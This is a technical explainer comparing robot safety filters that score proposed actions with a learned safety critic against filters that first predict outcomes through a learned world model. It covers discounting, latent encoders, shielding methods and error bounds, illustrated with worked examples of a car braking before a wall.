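# Safety filters that query a learned Q-function compared with safety filters that look ahead through a learned world model

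## Safety filters, safety critics and world models

A safety filter is a program that checks each action a robot's controller proposes before the robot carries it out. It replaces actions that would lead to a failure, such as a collision, and lets safe ones through. Engineers add filters because many robot controllers are now neural networks trained on demonstrations or rewards, and nobody can tell from such a network's weights what it will do in a new situation. A filter can check the controller's actions without any information about how it chose them. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, divides a filter's work into monitoring, which judges the proposed action, and intervention, which changes it.

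Monitoring requires some knowledge of the consequences of actions. An engineer can write down the equations of motion for a car on a dry road, but nobody can do this for a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, so the knowledge has to come from recorded data. A designer can train a safety critic, a function that takes the current situation and an action and returns a safety score. Alternatively, the designer can train a world model, which predicts the next situation, and have the filter evaluate the prediction. Both approaches use the same few definitions, which can be explained with the example of a car approaching an obstacle.

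### A car approaching an obstacle

A policy is any rule that picks an action from the current situation. The nominal policy drives the car towards its destination, and it may be a neural network, a hand-written controller or a person at the wheel. The fallback policy takes over when the filter rejects an action. It acts to keep the car as far from failure as possible, for example by braking hard or steering away from an obstacle.

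The failure set holds the states in which the failure has already happened, here those where the car touches the obstacle. A filter that refused only the actions leading straight into that set would act too late. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, give the example of a car at 80 km/h one metre from the curb: it has not hit anything yet, but even maximum braking cannot prevent the collision, whereas a kilometre away many actions would keep it safe. The unsafe set contains every state from which failure will follow whatever the car does, and it includes the failure set itself. (Sue and colleagues use the words differently: they call the doomed states irrecoverable and reserve "unsafe" for the failures.)

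Whether a state belongs to the unsafe set depends on speed as well as position. Suppose the obstacle is a wall across the whole road and the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. The car then needs about 31 metres to stop from 80 km/h and about 8 metres from 40 km/h. A car 20 metres from the wall is therefore safe at 40 km/h but unsafe at 80 km/h.

An ideal filter would override only actions that take the car out of the largest region in which it can stay safe. The fallback policy can keep the car inside that region from anywhere in it, so each correct decision leaves a safe action available for the next one. Some real filters let dangerous actions through, while others are conservative and refuse many safe ones. A conservative filter can prevent crashes but also keep the car from getting where it needs to go. Hsu, Hu and Fisac recall early self-driving prototypes that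 ended up on the off-ramp because they could not find a safe enough gap to merge into traffic.

### The margin function, the safety value and the safety critic

To compute any of this, a designer first needs a measure of how close the car is to failure right now. This is the margin function l, which is negative in the failure set and positive outside it. For the car, l can be the distance to the wall. No such formula exists for a spilled bag of sweets, so *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) trains a classifier on recorded camera images that people labeled as failures or not. The training loss is zero only when l is at least some fixed positive number δ on every safe image and at most −δ on every failure. The sign of the classifier's output is informative, but its size is much less so, because the output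 jumps at the edge of the failure set and is nearly flat elsewhere.

The margin describes only the present. The safety value V(z) looks at the whole future from state z: it is the lowest margin the system will ever reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. Fifty metres from the wall at 80 km/h, full braking stops the car about 19 metres short, so V is 19. Below 31 metres V is negative, and the states with negative V are exactly the unsafe set. V obeys a simple recursion, in which z′ is the state that follows z after action a:

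V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of V(z′) }

That is, the worst moment from now on is either the present or the worst moment that follows the best available action, whichever is worse.

Reinforcement learning, the standard method for training a system by trial and error, normally adds up a reward over time. A sum is the wrong measure for safety because good moments can offset a crash. Suppose one drive has margins of 20, 10, −1, 10 and 20 metres over five steps, and another keeps a steady 5 metres. The sums are 59 and 25, so the drive with the collision scores higher. The minima are −1 and 5, which ranks the drives correctly. Designers can make a sum work if they shape the reward carefully. Sue and colleagues make the penalty for entering the failure set grow with time, so that the usual discounting of later rewards cannot shrink it.

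A computer can solve the recursion for V on a grid of states when the system has few variables. The work grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Hsu, Hu and Fisac put the practical limit at about six. Beyond that, designers train a neural network to approximate the answer. The network is usually a safety critic, Q(z,a), which scores pairs of states and actions. The score measures how close the system will come to failure if it takes action a in state z and then acts as safely as it can, and V(z) is the highest score over all actions. If the car is 32 metres from the wall at 80 km/h and brakes at once, it stops a metre short. If it coasts for a tenth of a second first, it covers another 2.2 metres and can no longer stop in time. In that state, Q is therefore positive for braking and negative for coasting.

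Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced the rule by which most of these critics learn, the discounted safety update:

Q(z,a) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over a′ of Q(z′,a′) }

Here a′ ranges over the actions available in the next state z′, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) explains γ as the probability that the episode continues. The episode ends now with probability 1 − γ, in which case only the present margin counts. Otherwise, the lower of the present margin and the best achievable future value counts.

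The recursion is discounted because without the discount it can have many solutions. Suppose the car is parked 5 metres from the wall, so its next state is the same as its current one. The undiscounted recursion is then V = min{5, V}, which every value up to 5 satisfies. With a discount of γ = 0.99, it becomes V = 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × min{5, V}, and 5 is the only solution. In general, each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ (the update is a contraction), so the scores converge to a single answer as long as the margin function is bounded. As γ approaches 1, that answer approaches the undiscounted value. Convergence is guaranteed only for exact updates, not for a neural network trained on samples.

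The discount also introduces an error that can make an unsafe state look safe. For example, suppose a car is sliding on ice with no way to change its path, and its margins at successive steps are 4, 3, 2, 1 and then −1 permanently. The true safety value is −1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the update gives −0.8 at the step with margin 1, −0.52 and −0.17 at the two steps before that, and +0.25 at the start, which wrongly marks the car as safe. With γ = 0.99, the starting value is −0.86. Designers therefore want γ close to 1, although this slows convergence.

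During training, a computer stores many transitions, each with a state, an action, the margin and the next state, and adjusts the network until its score for the state and action matches the right-hand side of the update. The maximum over a′ is easy to find when the car can only steer left, steer right or go straight, since the computer can score all three actions. Because a robot arm has a continuum of actions, designers train a second network, the actor, to output the action with the highest score. The actor then serves as the fallback policy, so the same training run produces both the critic and the fallback.

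Another kind of critic estimates the discounted probability that the system will ever fail, from a signal that is 1 in failure and 0 everywhere else. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained one in *Learning to be Safe*. These critics learn only from actual failures and tend to learn slowly, while critics trained on a graded margin also learn from near misses.

Some of the original papers use the opposite sign convention. In *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, positive values mean failure, and the update takes a maximum where the one above takes a minimum.

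### Encoders, latent states and world models

So far z has stood for a list of known quantities such as position and speed. A car that perceives the road through a camera instead has images with tens of thousands of pixels, most of which show sky and asphalt, and a safety critic would have difficulty learning from that many. An encoder is a neural network that compresses the current images and sensor readings into a shorter vector, the latent state, and from here on z means that vector. A learned transition function takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. The encoder and the transition function together make up the world model. The model can simulate a drive by feeding the transition function its own predictions step after step, which researchers call imagination.

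Most of the filters compared in the following sections use one of two world-model designs, which differ mainly in where the encoder comes from.

DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, learns its encoder from scratch on the robot's own data. It keeps a recurrent state, a memory that it updates at every step from the previous memory, the previous latent code and the last action. The memory matters because a single frame does not show the car's speed. The encoder produces a latent code from the memory and the new image. A separate predictor estimates the same code from the memory alone, and training brings the two codes closer together. A decoder learns to reconstruct the image from the memory and the encoder's code, which forces them to retain the image's content. Further outputs predict the reward and whether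 the episode continues. To imagine the future, the model uses the predicted code in place of the encoder's, so it needs no more images. The latent state that a filter works with is the memory and the code together. In the simulated car task of Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, it came to 544 numbers for an image of 128 by 128 pixels.

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, a vision network that other researchers trained on a large, general collection of images, as its encoder. DINOv2 divides each frame into patches and turns each patch into a vector of features. Zhou and colleagues freeze this network and train only the transition function, a transformer that predicts the next frame's features from the features and actions of the last few frames. Using several frames lets the model infer speed, which DreamerV3 does with its recurrent memory. The loss is the squared difference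 between predicted and actual features, so training needs only recorded trajectories, without rewards or image reconstruction. The latent state is much larger than DreamerV3's. For their robot arm, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy used 256 patches with 384 numbers each, about 180 times the size of the latent state for their simulated car.

Both kinds of filter can distinguish two situations only if the encoder gives them different latent states. If a car at 40 km/h and a car at 80 km/h had the same latent state, the filter would have to treat them alike. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) state this limit as a formal proposition in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*.

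A world model can also generate training data for the critic. The critic has to learn from states near failure, and collecting those on a real robot means crashes and spills. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy ran the discounted safety update on transitions generated by the world model. In the car task, they encoded a randomly chosen recorded observation, let the world model predict at most 25 steps from there, and trained the critic and fallback policy on the result. The limit was meant to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the data. The world model's mistakes carry over to a critic trained this way, even if the finished filter never predicts future states.

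### From action checks to latent safety filters

Fisac and colleagues published the discounted safety update in May 2019. In October 2020 two groups used learned critics that estimate the probability of failure to check actions one at a time. SQRL, by Srinivasan and colleagues, blocks actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, while *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) hands control to a separately trained recovery policy instead. In December 2021 *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced latent shielding, a form of lookahead in latent space that predicts several possible futures in a Dreamer-type world model and overrides the action if too many of them contain a violation. In 2025 Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy combined the two approaches by training a worst-moment critic inside a world model and applying it to predicted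 latent states. In September 2025 *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presented a filter that could run with the critic alone or with a prediction step before it. By November 2026 Mootz and colleagues could list a family of latent safety filters, some of which switch to a fallback policy while others adjust the proposed action smoothly.

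A designer who has trained both a critic and a world model must decide whether the filter should score a proposed action directly with the critic or first predict its outcome with the world model. The choice depends on how long a prediction takes, how errors in the critic and the world model affect each filter, and how well each filter works from camera images.

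## How each filter checks one proposed action

At every control step, a filter receives the latest camera images and sensor readings, along with the action a that the nominal policy proposes. It has a fraction of a second to select the action sent to the motors. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), a paper on robot policies that follow written instructions, divides checks into implicit ones, which score an action directly, and explicit ones, which predict the future and then evaluate it. A critic-only filter is implicit, and a lookahead filter is explicit.

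### One step of the critic-only filter

The critic-only filter makes two network calls before it decides:

1. The encoder turns the images and sensor readings into the latent state z.
2. The safety critic computes Q(z,a).

If the score is at least the threshold ε, the robot carries out a. Otherwise, the filter calls the fallback policy, and the robot carries out the action it returns for z.

In theory ε can be zero, because a negative score means that failure will follow. Designers set it higher to allow for errors in the learned critic and delays in the system. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) used 0.2 for a simulated car and 0.05 for a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. Each threshold is relative to the scale of its margin function, so thresholds from different systems are not comparable.

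After refusing an action, a filter can search for a substitute closer to the original than the fallback policy's choice. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) presents a critic-only filter for robot arms that also takes a safety rule in ordinary language as input. The encoder, part of an existing robot control network, compresses the images, the rule and the arm's joint readings into 2,048 numbers. When the critic's score for an action is too low, the filter draws several actions from the fallback policy and several random variations on the refused action. It scores them all and executes the passing action nearest to the original. This worked better overall than executing the first action drawn from the fallback policy.

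Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues go further and drop the plain threshold. Their filter looks for the action nearest to the nominal one that satisfies

Q(z,a) − ε ≥ α (V(z) − ε)

where α is a number between 0 and 1, and the filter computes V(z) by scoring the fallback policy's action for z. With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.85, a robot at a safety value of 0.45 may take any action that scores at least 0.39. At a safety value of 0.15 it needs at least 0.135. The permitted drop shrinks from 0.06 to 0.015 as the robot nears the unsafe set, so the filter slows the robot gradually where a plain threshold would do nothing until the last moment and then switch. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) applies a similar condition to a robot hand and searches along the line between the nominal action and the fallback action. Filters of this type have to score many candidate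 actions per step, up to thousands in the system of Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues. A lookahead filter would need a prediction for every one of them, which makes the computing time of a prediction matter much more.

### One step of the lookahead filter

The simplest lookahead filter predicts a single step. It makes four network calls before it decides:

1. The encoder turns the images and sensor readings into z.
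2. The transition function predicts the next latent state z′ from z and a.
3. The fallback policy gives an action a′ for z′.
4. The safety critic computes Q(z′,a′).

The result approximates V(z′) because training pushes the fallback policy towards the highest-scoring action. If the robot has only a few possible actions, the filter can skip the third call and score them all. The robot carries out a if the result exceeds the threshold. Otherwise the filter calls the fallback policy again, this time for z, because a′ was meant for a state the robot has not reached.

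Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy used this rule with a threshold of 0.4 for a simulated arm that lifts a block from between two others without toppling them. With a real arm and a bag of sweets, they used a threshold of 0.3 and ran the filter 15 times a second. Tabbara and colleagues used the same critic and threshold for both modes of their filter.

The prediction adds no information about the world because, as Mootz and colleagues point out, a safety value computed on a predicted latent state is still a function of z and a, just like Q(z,a). The two filters differ in the state-action pair on which they evaluate the critic. A critic-only filter needs an accurate score for the nominal policy's action, while a lookahead filter needs one for the fallback policy's action in the next state. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues observe that the training data usually come from the fallback policy alone and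 contain few actions like those a task controller proposes. The lookahead filter therefore evaluates the critic closer to its training data, but it relies on the transition function to predict the nominal action's effect correctly.

### When the two rules agree

Suppose that the critic, the fallback policy and the transition function are all exact, and that the discount factor γ is so close to 1 that its effect disappears. The critic's score is then

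Q(z,a) = min{ l(z), V(z′) }

The critic-only filter compares this minimum with ε, and the lookahead filter compares V(z′) with ε. If the present margin l(z) is above ε, the minimum is above ε exactly when V(z′) is, so the two filters make the same decision.

With a threshold of zero, the rules therefore agree everywhere outside the failure set. With a positive threshold, they can differ in a thin layer around that set. For example, suppose a car close to an obstacle has a margin function value of 0.1, and the proposed action would drive it away to a state with a safety value of 0.3. At a threshold of 0.2, the lookahead filter accepts the action. The critic-only filter scores it 0.1 and rejects it, as it would any action from that state, so the fallback policy has to drive the car out of the layer.

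Discounting separates the rules over a wider range of states. With γ below 1, the critic's score follows the discounted safety update:

Q(z,a) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), V(z′) }

Suppose γ = 0.95, the current margin l(z) is 1, the next state's value V(z′) is 0.18, and the threshold ε is 0.2. The critic-only filter accepts the action because its score, 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.18 = 0.221, is above the threshold. The lookahead filter refuses the same action because V(z′) is below the threshold. The filters disagree even though no network has made an error, because the critic's score gives the current margin a 5% weight, so a large current margin can raise the score of an action that leads to a less safe state.

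Whenever V(z′) is below l(z), the critic-only score is higher than the lookahead score by (1 − γ)(l(z) − V(z′)), here 0.041. With γ = 0.95, a margin of 1 and a threshold of 0.2, the critic-only filter accepts next states with values down to about 0.158. At γ = 0.99, this limit rises to about 0.192, much closer to the threshold. With a threshold of zero and γ = 0.95, the filter would accept next states with values down to −0.053, including some inside the unsafe set.

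A designer can cancel this offset by comparing the critic-only score with (1 − γ) l(z) + γ ε, which is 0.24 in the example. If the designer uses the same threshold for both, as Tabbara and colleagues did, the offset becomes part of any measured difference between the filters.

The lookahead filter is still somewhat optimistic, because V(z′) is itself discounted. For the car sliding on ice with γ = 0.9, the critic-only filter scores the start at +0.25, while the lookahead filter scores it at −0.17, the value of the next state. Predicting the next state removes one step of discounting, which in this case is enough to get the sign right.

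### Predicting more than one step

A lookahead filter that simulates more than one step has to assume which policy will choose the actions after the first. It can assume that the nominal policy stays in control, or that the fallback policy takes over after the proposed action. The two assumptions lead to different guarantees and different mistakes.

The latent shield of He and colleagues simulates futures that start with the proposed action and then follow the nominal policy, with a little noise added to the policy's actions so that the samples also cover less likely paths. A classifier labels each predicted latent state as safe or unsafe, and the shield uses no critic. If too many futures fail, the shield tests the other available actions in the same way until one passes. If none passes, it picks an action at random.

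With a correct model and enough samples, this check bounds the probability of a failure within the next H steps under the nominal policy, but it doesn't cover later steps. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 80 km/h, the nominal policy never brakes, and the filter decides ten times a second. With a horizon of 10 steps, the filter first predicts a collision when the car is 22 metres from the wall, but the car needs 31 metres to stop. A horizon of 15 steps would give enough warning. With 30 steps, the filter would intervene at about 67 metres, although the car could safely continue for another 30 metres or so before braking. A rollout of the nominal policy misses failures when the horizon is short, and makes the filter conservative when the horizon is long because it ignores the filter's ability to intervene later.

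*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) adds critics to this check so that it can look further ahead without simulating more steps. Its filter for Atari video games samples 512 futures of 15 steps each, or 7,680 evaluations of the transition function. At the end of each future, two critics estimate the cost that the nominal policy will still incur. The filter uses the lower estimate, because overestimates would make it needlessly strict. Each failure has a fixed cost C, discounted by γ for each step of delay. If the total for a future is below γ^(T−1) C, no failure can occur in the first T steps, because even a failure at step T would add that much to the total. The paper sets T to 30, so the critics cover the last 15 steps.

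The filter accepts the action if at least 507 of the 512 futures (99%) pass. Goodall and Belardinelli set this threshold 0.09 above their 90% target to allow for sampling error. If the model is correct, their first theorem implies that an estimate from 512 samples is within 0.09 of the true value with a probability of about 0.9995. The true chance of staying safe for 30 steps is then at least 90%, provided the critics are also accurate. With a learned model, the guarantee needs further conditions on the model's error.

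The alternative is to assume that the fallback policy takes over. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) simulates the proposed action for one step and then the fallback policy. The filter accepts the action if the path avoids the failure set and ends in a terminal set, a region where the fallback policy can keep the system safe forever. For a car, this can be the set of states where it has stopped short of the wall. Forty metres from the wall at 80 km/h, the car can coast for a tenth of a second and still stop about 7 metres short, so the filter accepts coasting. At 32 metres the filter rejects coasting, and the car brakes in time.

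If the model is exact and the fallback policy can reach the terminal set from the first state, this check of a finite path guarantees safety for all time. Each accepted action leads to a state from which the fallback policy can reach the terminal set. At the next step, the filter either accepts another such action or follows the path it has already checked. After one step along that path, the rest remains valid, and the end can always be extended because the fallback policy never leaves the terminal set. Mootz and colleagues prove this guarantee for systems without randomness.

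A short horizon makes this filter too cautious, the opposite of its effect on a nominal rollout. Braking from 80 km/h to a stop takes 28 steps of 0.1 seconds. With a horizon of 20 steps, the predicted car never stops, so the filter refuses every action at that speed, even on an empty road.

The filter can also be too conservative because it judges whether the fallback policy would succeed, even though the nominal policy might be safe. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) call this "safety evaluation on backup" in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. For example, when a car is about to cross a railway line, Bastani's filter refuses to let it go on because braking after the next step would stop it on the rails. The car could instead cross first and then brake safely on the other side. A method called gatekeeper handles this case by testing many moments for the switch to the fallback policy and choosing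 the latest one that works. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the nominal action alone in every state where Bastani's method does. Gatekeeper needs more rollouts, but they can run in parallel.

These methods were designed for known dynamics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) replaces the known equations with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty range for each prediction. The filter checks whether the system can return to the terminal set within N steps despite that uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

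Camera-based filters face another obstacle, since nobody can write down a terminal set for a bag of sweets in terms of DINOv2 features. A critic can take its place. After the proposed action, the fallback policy chooses the actions, and the filter computes

min{ l(z₁), l(z₂), …, l(z_{H−1}), V(z_H) }

where z₁ to z_H are the predicted latent states. For H = 1 this is the one-step lookahead filter. With exact functions and no discount, the result is the same for every H, because the formula is just the recursion for V written out several times. Hsu and colleagues reach a matching conclusion from the other direction: Bastani's method becomes the one-step filter if its terminal set is the largest possible safe set and its fallback policy is the best possible one. A longer rollout is therefore useful only if it corrects errors in the critic without adding larger ones from the model. If the model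 and the margin function are right, the rollout itself certifies the first H − 1 predicted states, and everything after them depends on the critic.

### Training in imagination and predicting at run time

Researchers use "model-free" both for filters that make no predictions at run time and for critics trained without a world model. These are separate choices. A designer can train the critic on transitions from the robot or a conventional simulator, or on transitions that a learned world model generates. In either case, the finished filter can score the action directly or predict its outcome first.

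| | No prediction at run time | Prediction at run time |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic trained on real or simulator transitions** | Sue and colleagues; Tabbara, Yang and Sibai; *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*; Tabbara and colleagues, critic-only mode | Tabbara and colleagues, lookahead mode |
| **Critic trained in imagination** | Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues | Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy; Goodall and Belardinelli |

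The table omits the filters of He and colleagues and of Bastani because they use no critic. The same type of critic can appear in different cells. The original SQRL filter scored actions directly with a failure-probability critic. For a comparison with their own method, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy trained the same type of critic in imagination and applied it to predicted latent states.

Sue and colleagues use no learned model at any stage. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues call their filter model-free, and it also runs without predictions, but it depends on a world model in two ways. The world model's encoder produces the latent state z, and the critic was trained on transitions imagined by the world model. The training target for Q(z,a) therefore included the critic's score at the next latent state that the world model predicted. In effect, the critic learned to reproduce the answer a lookahead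 filter would compute, so the filter doesn't need to look ahead at run time.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes how a world model that predicts harmless outcomes for unsafe actions makes the critic overconfident, so the filter intervenes too late. Suppose a world model trained mostly on gentle lifts predicts that an open bag stays upright when the arm jerks it. A critic trained on these predictions will score the jerk as safe, even if the filter itself makes no predictions. The lookahead filter makes the same mistake because it uses the faulty prediction directly. If the designer later corrects the transition function, the lookahead filter's predictions improve immediately, although its critic still needs retraining. The critic-only filter does not change until someone retrains its critic.

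Training the critic on simulator transitions avoids the need for a world model, but the critic then depends on the simulator. The critic for the robot hand learned in thousands of parallel simulated environments, so its scores are accurate for the real hand only to the extent that the simulated physics is. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates its parallel experience with copies of a learned model, so it doesn't need such a simulator, but the model's errors affect the critic again.

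Training the critic on real or simulator transitions, rather than in imagination, lets the designer adjust the encoder at the same time, so that the latent state comes to represent what matters for safety. Tabbara and colleagues did this for some of their filters. The existing transition function had learned to predict the old encoder's latent states, so those filters could run only in critic-only mode unless the team retrained the world model. A critic-only filter built on a recurrent world model such as DreamerV3 still has to run part of the model at every step to update the memory inside z.

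## What theory says about critic errors and model errors

An error in a filter's score changes its decision only if the error is larger than the gap between the exact score and the threshold. If an action's exact score is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.20, a learned score of 0.25 still gives the right decision, but a learned score of 0.15 makes the filter refuse a safe action. Comparing the two filters therefore requires knowing how large the error in each score can get. A hat marks a learned quantity, so Q̂ is the trained critic and ẑ′ is the predicted next latent state, while Q, V and z′ are exact.

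### The error in a single decision

The critic-only filter computes Q̂(z,a) and the exact answer is Q(z,a), so its error is simply the critic error at the nominal action.

The lookahead filter computes Q̂(ẑ′,a′), where a′ is the fallback policy's action for the predicted state. The exact answer is V(z′), and the difference splits into three parts:

Q̂(ẑ′,a′) − V(z′) = [Q̂(ẑ′,a′) − Q(ẑ′,a′)] + [Q(ẑ′,a′) − V(ẑ′)] + [V(ẑ′) − V(z′)]

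The left bracket is the critic error at the fallback action in the predicted state. The middle bracket is zero if the fallback policy picks the best action and negative otherwise, so it can only make the filter more cautious, and the bounds below leave it out. The right bracket is the effect of the model error, the distance between ẑ′ and z′. Its size depends on how fast V changes from one state to the next. The Lipschitz constant L_V is the largest change in V per unit of distance between two states, so this bracket is at most L_V times the model error. This gives:

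- critic-only error ≤ critic error at the nominal action
- lookahead error ≤ critic error at the fallback action + L_V × model error

For the car that brakes at 8 m/s², V is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. Near 80 km/h, V changes by 1 for each metre of position and by 2.8 for each metre per second of speed, so L_V is about 3.

Suppose the model error is 0.02 and the critic error is 0.15 at the nominal action but 0.05 at the fallback action, which appeared far more often in the critic's training data. With L_V = 3, the lookahead bound is 0.05 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.11, which is below the critic-only error of 0.15. With L_V = 20, the bound is 0.05 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.45, three times the critic-only error. The bound equals the critic-only error at L_V = 5.

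L_V and the model error both depend on the scale of the latent state. Doubling every number in the latent state doubles the model error and halves L_V, so their product stays the same. A small prediction error for one encoder therefore does not show by itself that its filter is safer than a filter built on another encoder.

The example treats the critic's errors and the model's errors as separate, which is reasonable if the critic learned from real or simulator transitions. A critic trained in imagination learned to match a target that contains the score at ẑ′. If it misses that target by f, its error at the nominal action can be as large as

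f + γ × (critic error at the fallback action + L_V × model error)

This is γ times the lookahead bound, plus the fitting error f. With γ = 0.99 and L_V = 20, it comes to 0.446 + f, so the critic-only filter has hardly any advantage left. It can still do better in practice, because a network fitted to many neighbouring transitions may average out prediction errors that point in different directions, but the worst-case analysis does not imply this.

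The same argument can bound the critic error everywhere. Each score's error includes γ times the next score's error, so the errors add up to at most (f + γ × L_V × model error)/(1 − γ). Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues trained with γ = 0.995. For L_V = 3, a model error of 0.02 and a perfect fit (f = 0), the bound is about 12. Their margins lie between −1 and 1, so no error can exceed 2 and the bound is useless here. A designer has to measure the critic's error instead.

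### How steep the safety value can be

Since L_V decides the comparison, it would help to know it in advance. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove a bound in terms of L_l, the Lipschitz constant of the margin function, and L_f, the constant of the dynamics. L_f is the largest factor by which the distance between two states can grow in one step when the system takes the same action in both. If γL_f is below 1, then

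L_V ≤ L_l × max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }

The proof compares the discounted safety values of two nearby states. If the present margin determines the value, the values differ by at most L_l times the distance between the states. If the future determines it, the present margin contributes at most (1 − γ)L_l times that distance, and the next state contributes at most γL_f L_V times it. So L_V ≤ (1 − γ)L_l + γL_f L_V, which bounds L_V only if γL_f is below 1.

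When the dynamics never increase the distance between states (L_f ≤ 1), V is no steeper than the margin function. With γ = 0.99, the bound is twice L_l at L_f = 1.005, and the theorem gives no bound from L_f = 1.0101 upward. If differences between states grow by 20% per step, the theorem gives a bound only for γ below 0.833. At γ = 0.8 that bound is 5 × L_l, but this discount factor gives an effective horizon of only about five steps, and a low discount factor can make doomed states look safe.

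Even the coasting car fails the condition, because two cars coasting at different speeds drift apart. L_f is 1.05 for steps of a tenth of a second, with position in metres and speed in metres per second. The car's margin, its distance to the wall, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, while L_V is about 3 near 80 km/h.

Without the condition, V can be arbitrarily steep even if the margin is smooth. Suppose a pencil is balanced on its tip with nothing to catch it, its tilt x grows by 20% per step, and the margin is 1 − x with a floor of −1. An upright pencil stays up, so its safety value V is 1. A pencil with a tilt of 0.01 has a margin of 0.99, but it will fall, and with γ = 0.99 its safety value is −0.57. A model error of 0.01 in the tilt would therefore reverse the lookahead filter's decision. The slope of V between upright and a tilted state is even steeper for smaller tilts.

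A hand that could steady the pencil would make V much smoother without changing L_f. The theorem does not cover this effect because its proof applies the same action in both states, so its condition is sufficient but not necessary. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues add that their assumptions are not guaranteed to hold in a learned latent space, whose continuity is not well understood, and that contacts can make L_f large. They use the theorem mainly as a reason to keep the margin function smooth.

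Classifier margins jump at the edge of the failure set. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues trained their baseline classifiers to jump by at least 1.5, from −0.75 to 0.75. Two images can be nearly identical even though the first sweet has just left the bag in one of them. If their latent states are 0.05 apart and their margins differ by 1.5, the margin's Lipschitz constant L_l is at least 30.

If every margin is close to 0.75 or −0.75, the undiscounted V also stays close to one of those two values and jumps between them at the edge of the unsafe set, where the filter has to decide. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 makes almost no difference, because hardly any states have scores between 0 and 0.5.

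However, a large L_V overstates the danger away from that edge. If V is a step, a model error of 0.02 can change the decision only when the next state is within 0.02 of the edge. The step also hurts the critic-only filter because a neural network blurs sharp jumps and its errors are likely to be largest there. Penalizing the classifier's slope during training can smooth the margin, and experiments have tested this on real filters.

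### Predicting several steps

Model errors grow during a rollout for two reasons. Each step adds a new prediction error, and the dynamics stretch or shrink the errors already there. If d is the one-step model error and G is the growth factor per step, the error after H steps is at most

d × (1 + G + G² + … + G^(H−1))

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) showed that the Lipschitz constant of the learned model plays a central role in this multi-step error. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes compounding error as a major problem for models trained on prediction loss alone, and recommends constraining the model's Lipschitz constant. For d = 0.02, the bound on the model error is:

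| Growth per step | H = 1 | H = 5 | H = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

The growth factor can come from the real dynamics or the learned model, whichever gives the smaller value. Using the real dynamics requires the one-step error to be small at the predicted states, which may be out of distribution. The fallback policy also affects how fast errors grow, because it reacts to the predicted state. A policy that brings the robot to rest can limit errors, while one that reaches for an object can turn a small position error into a missed grasp.

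The H-step lookahead filter takes the minimum of the predicted margins and the final safety value. Changing each number in a list by at most some amount changes the minimum by at most that amount. The error in the filter's score is therefore at most the largest of these:

- L_l × the model error at each step before H
- critic error at step H + L_V × the model error at step H

With L_V = 3, a growth factor of 1.2 and a critic error of 0.05, the second quantity is 0.11 for H = 1, 0.50 for H = 5 and 4.4 for H = 15.

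A longer prediction barely reduces the critic error. With the undiscounted minimum, the full error can remain. If the filter applies the discounted safety update H times, each update multiplies the error by at most γ, so a factor of γ^H remains. With γ = 0.99 and H = 5, this factor is 0.951, and a critic error of 0.05 becomes 0.048. Meanwhile, even for a system whose errors shrink by 10% per step, predicting five steps instead of one raises the model's contribution from 0.06 to 0.25, so by the worst-case bound a longer prediction almost never helps.

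A longer rollout can still help if the lowest margin falls within the predicted steps. Suppose the predicted margins are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the critic scores the last state 0.9 instead of the correct 0.5. The filter's score is the minimum of these values, which is 0.1 either way. If the correct final value is −0.2, the filter wrongly accepts the action at a threshold of 0, but its score is too high by only 0.3, while the critic's is too high by 1.1. The lowest predicted margin therefore limits how much the critic's overestimates can raise the score. It does not limit the effect of underestimates, so if the critic wrongly scores the last state −0.3, the filter still rejects the action.

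The critic may also be more accurate at the end of the rollout than at the start. For example, it is easier to judge whether a car is safe when it has stopped short of the wall than when it is moving at 80 km/h. Bastani's terminal set is the extreme case. The designer knows every state in it is safe, so no critic error remains.

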